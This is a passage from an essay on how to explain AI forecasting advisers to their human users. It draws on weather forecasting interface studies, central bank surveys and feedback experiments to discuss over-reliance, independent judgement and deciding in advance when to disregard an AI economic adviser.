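Weather forecasters also have to act on predictions about a complex system, and they find out within days whether they were right. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) used studies of forecasters in Korea to identify what an explanation of a rainfall model should show, including how well the model performs in different kinds of rainfall, how it produced its prediction and how certain that prediction is.

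*Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* similarly recommends explaining which groups of indicators drive an economic forecast, how their roles change as conditions change, and how certain all this is. Both lists include the model's behaviour under different conditions, which a breakdown of a single forecast leaves out. An adviser with an average error of 0.2 percentage points might miss by 0.1 in calm quarters and by 1.0 in the occasional turbulent one, and a board in a turbulent quarter needs to know the larger error.

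Forecasters may also learn from examples, as the grandmasters did. In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a tool that finds past cases that look similar to the current one and involve the same weather mechanism. It also gives the probability that it has identified the mechanism correctly. An economic version might show a board the five past quarters that the adviser treats as most like the present one. If all five came from ordinary recessions and the board was facing a pandemic, any member could see that the comparisons were poor.

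The Korean interface increased users' trust and helped them make decisions, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Researchers in the United States have relied on interviews. Cains, Wirz and colleagues asked 16 National Weather Service forecasters how a model's training, inputs and performance affected their trust in it (*Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, 2024). Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters about using AI in their daily work (*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*). Interviews can show what forecasters want, but the apartment experiments suggest that seeing more of a model may not improve anyone's estimates.

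### Weeks to study a model, or an hour

According to Central Banking's 2026 survey, *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, most central banks' economics departments now use machine learning or AI alongside their traditional models. An analyst in one of these departments may have weeks to study an AI adviser, which is enough time to change its inputs, test rival explanations and compare several dictionaries of features. Too much information is therefore less of a problem for the analyst than for someone who must absorb it in one sitting.

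Analysts can also give feedback on an AI's analysis, rather than only accept or reject its final answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) argues for seeing AI as more than a second opinion. In one experiment covered by the 2024 review, physical therapists saw an AI's analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback on individual features before it made its assessment. The resulting assessments were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone. An economist could similarly tell an adviser that truck traffic had fallen because of a snowstorm, not weak demand. This works only if the adviser's components have meanings that economists recognise, so it is better suited to a model like Deep-π* than to the raw activations of a language model.

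A board member with only an hour can't do any of this, and a page of Shapley values might have the same effect as the apartment formula. It would probably be more useful to give the member a short warning that current conditions are unlike the training data, the adviser's record in the most similar periods, and the staff's own forecast. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from laypeople pricing apartments and forecasters predicting rain.

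It may also matter when the board sees the adviser's forecast. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. As a remedy of the second kind, board members could write down their own forecasts before they see the adviser's, as participants did in the third apartment experiment.

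This would also help keep the members' judgements independent. Suppose each of five members has a 40 per cent chance of noticing that the advice is wrong. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one notices is 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). If they all read the same persuasive explanation first, they may all notice the error or all miss it, and the chance could fall back towards 40 per cent. A member who notices still has to convince the others, and an explanation could help by giving that member a specific assumption to challenge. The experiments described above mostly tested people who decided alone, so they can't show how often this would work.

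*AI Knows Best?* also leaves open whether overloaded teachers would follow an AI without reading its explanations carefully. Electricity grid operators face severe time pressure too, because one congested line can set off failures that end in a blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose. Comparing plans may be quicker than studying the reasons for one, but the paper's account of GridOptions doesn't include a test of this.

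In a bank run that unfolds within hours, the official on duty would have little time to study explanations of the AI adviser's forecasts. The analysts would have to explain the adviser beforehand, by finding the conditions in which its forecasts become unreliable. The board could then decide in advance when the official should disregard it, for example once withdrawals exceed any in its training data.
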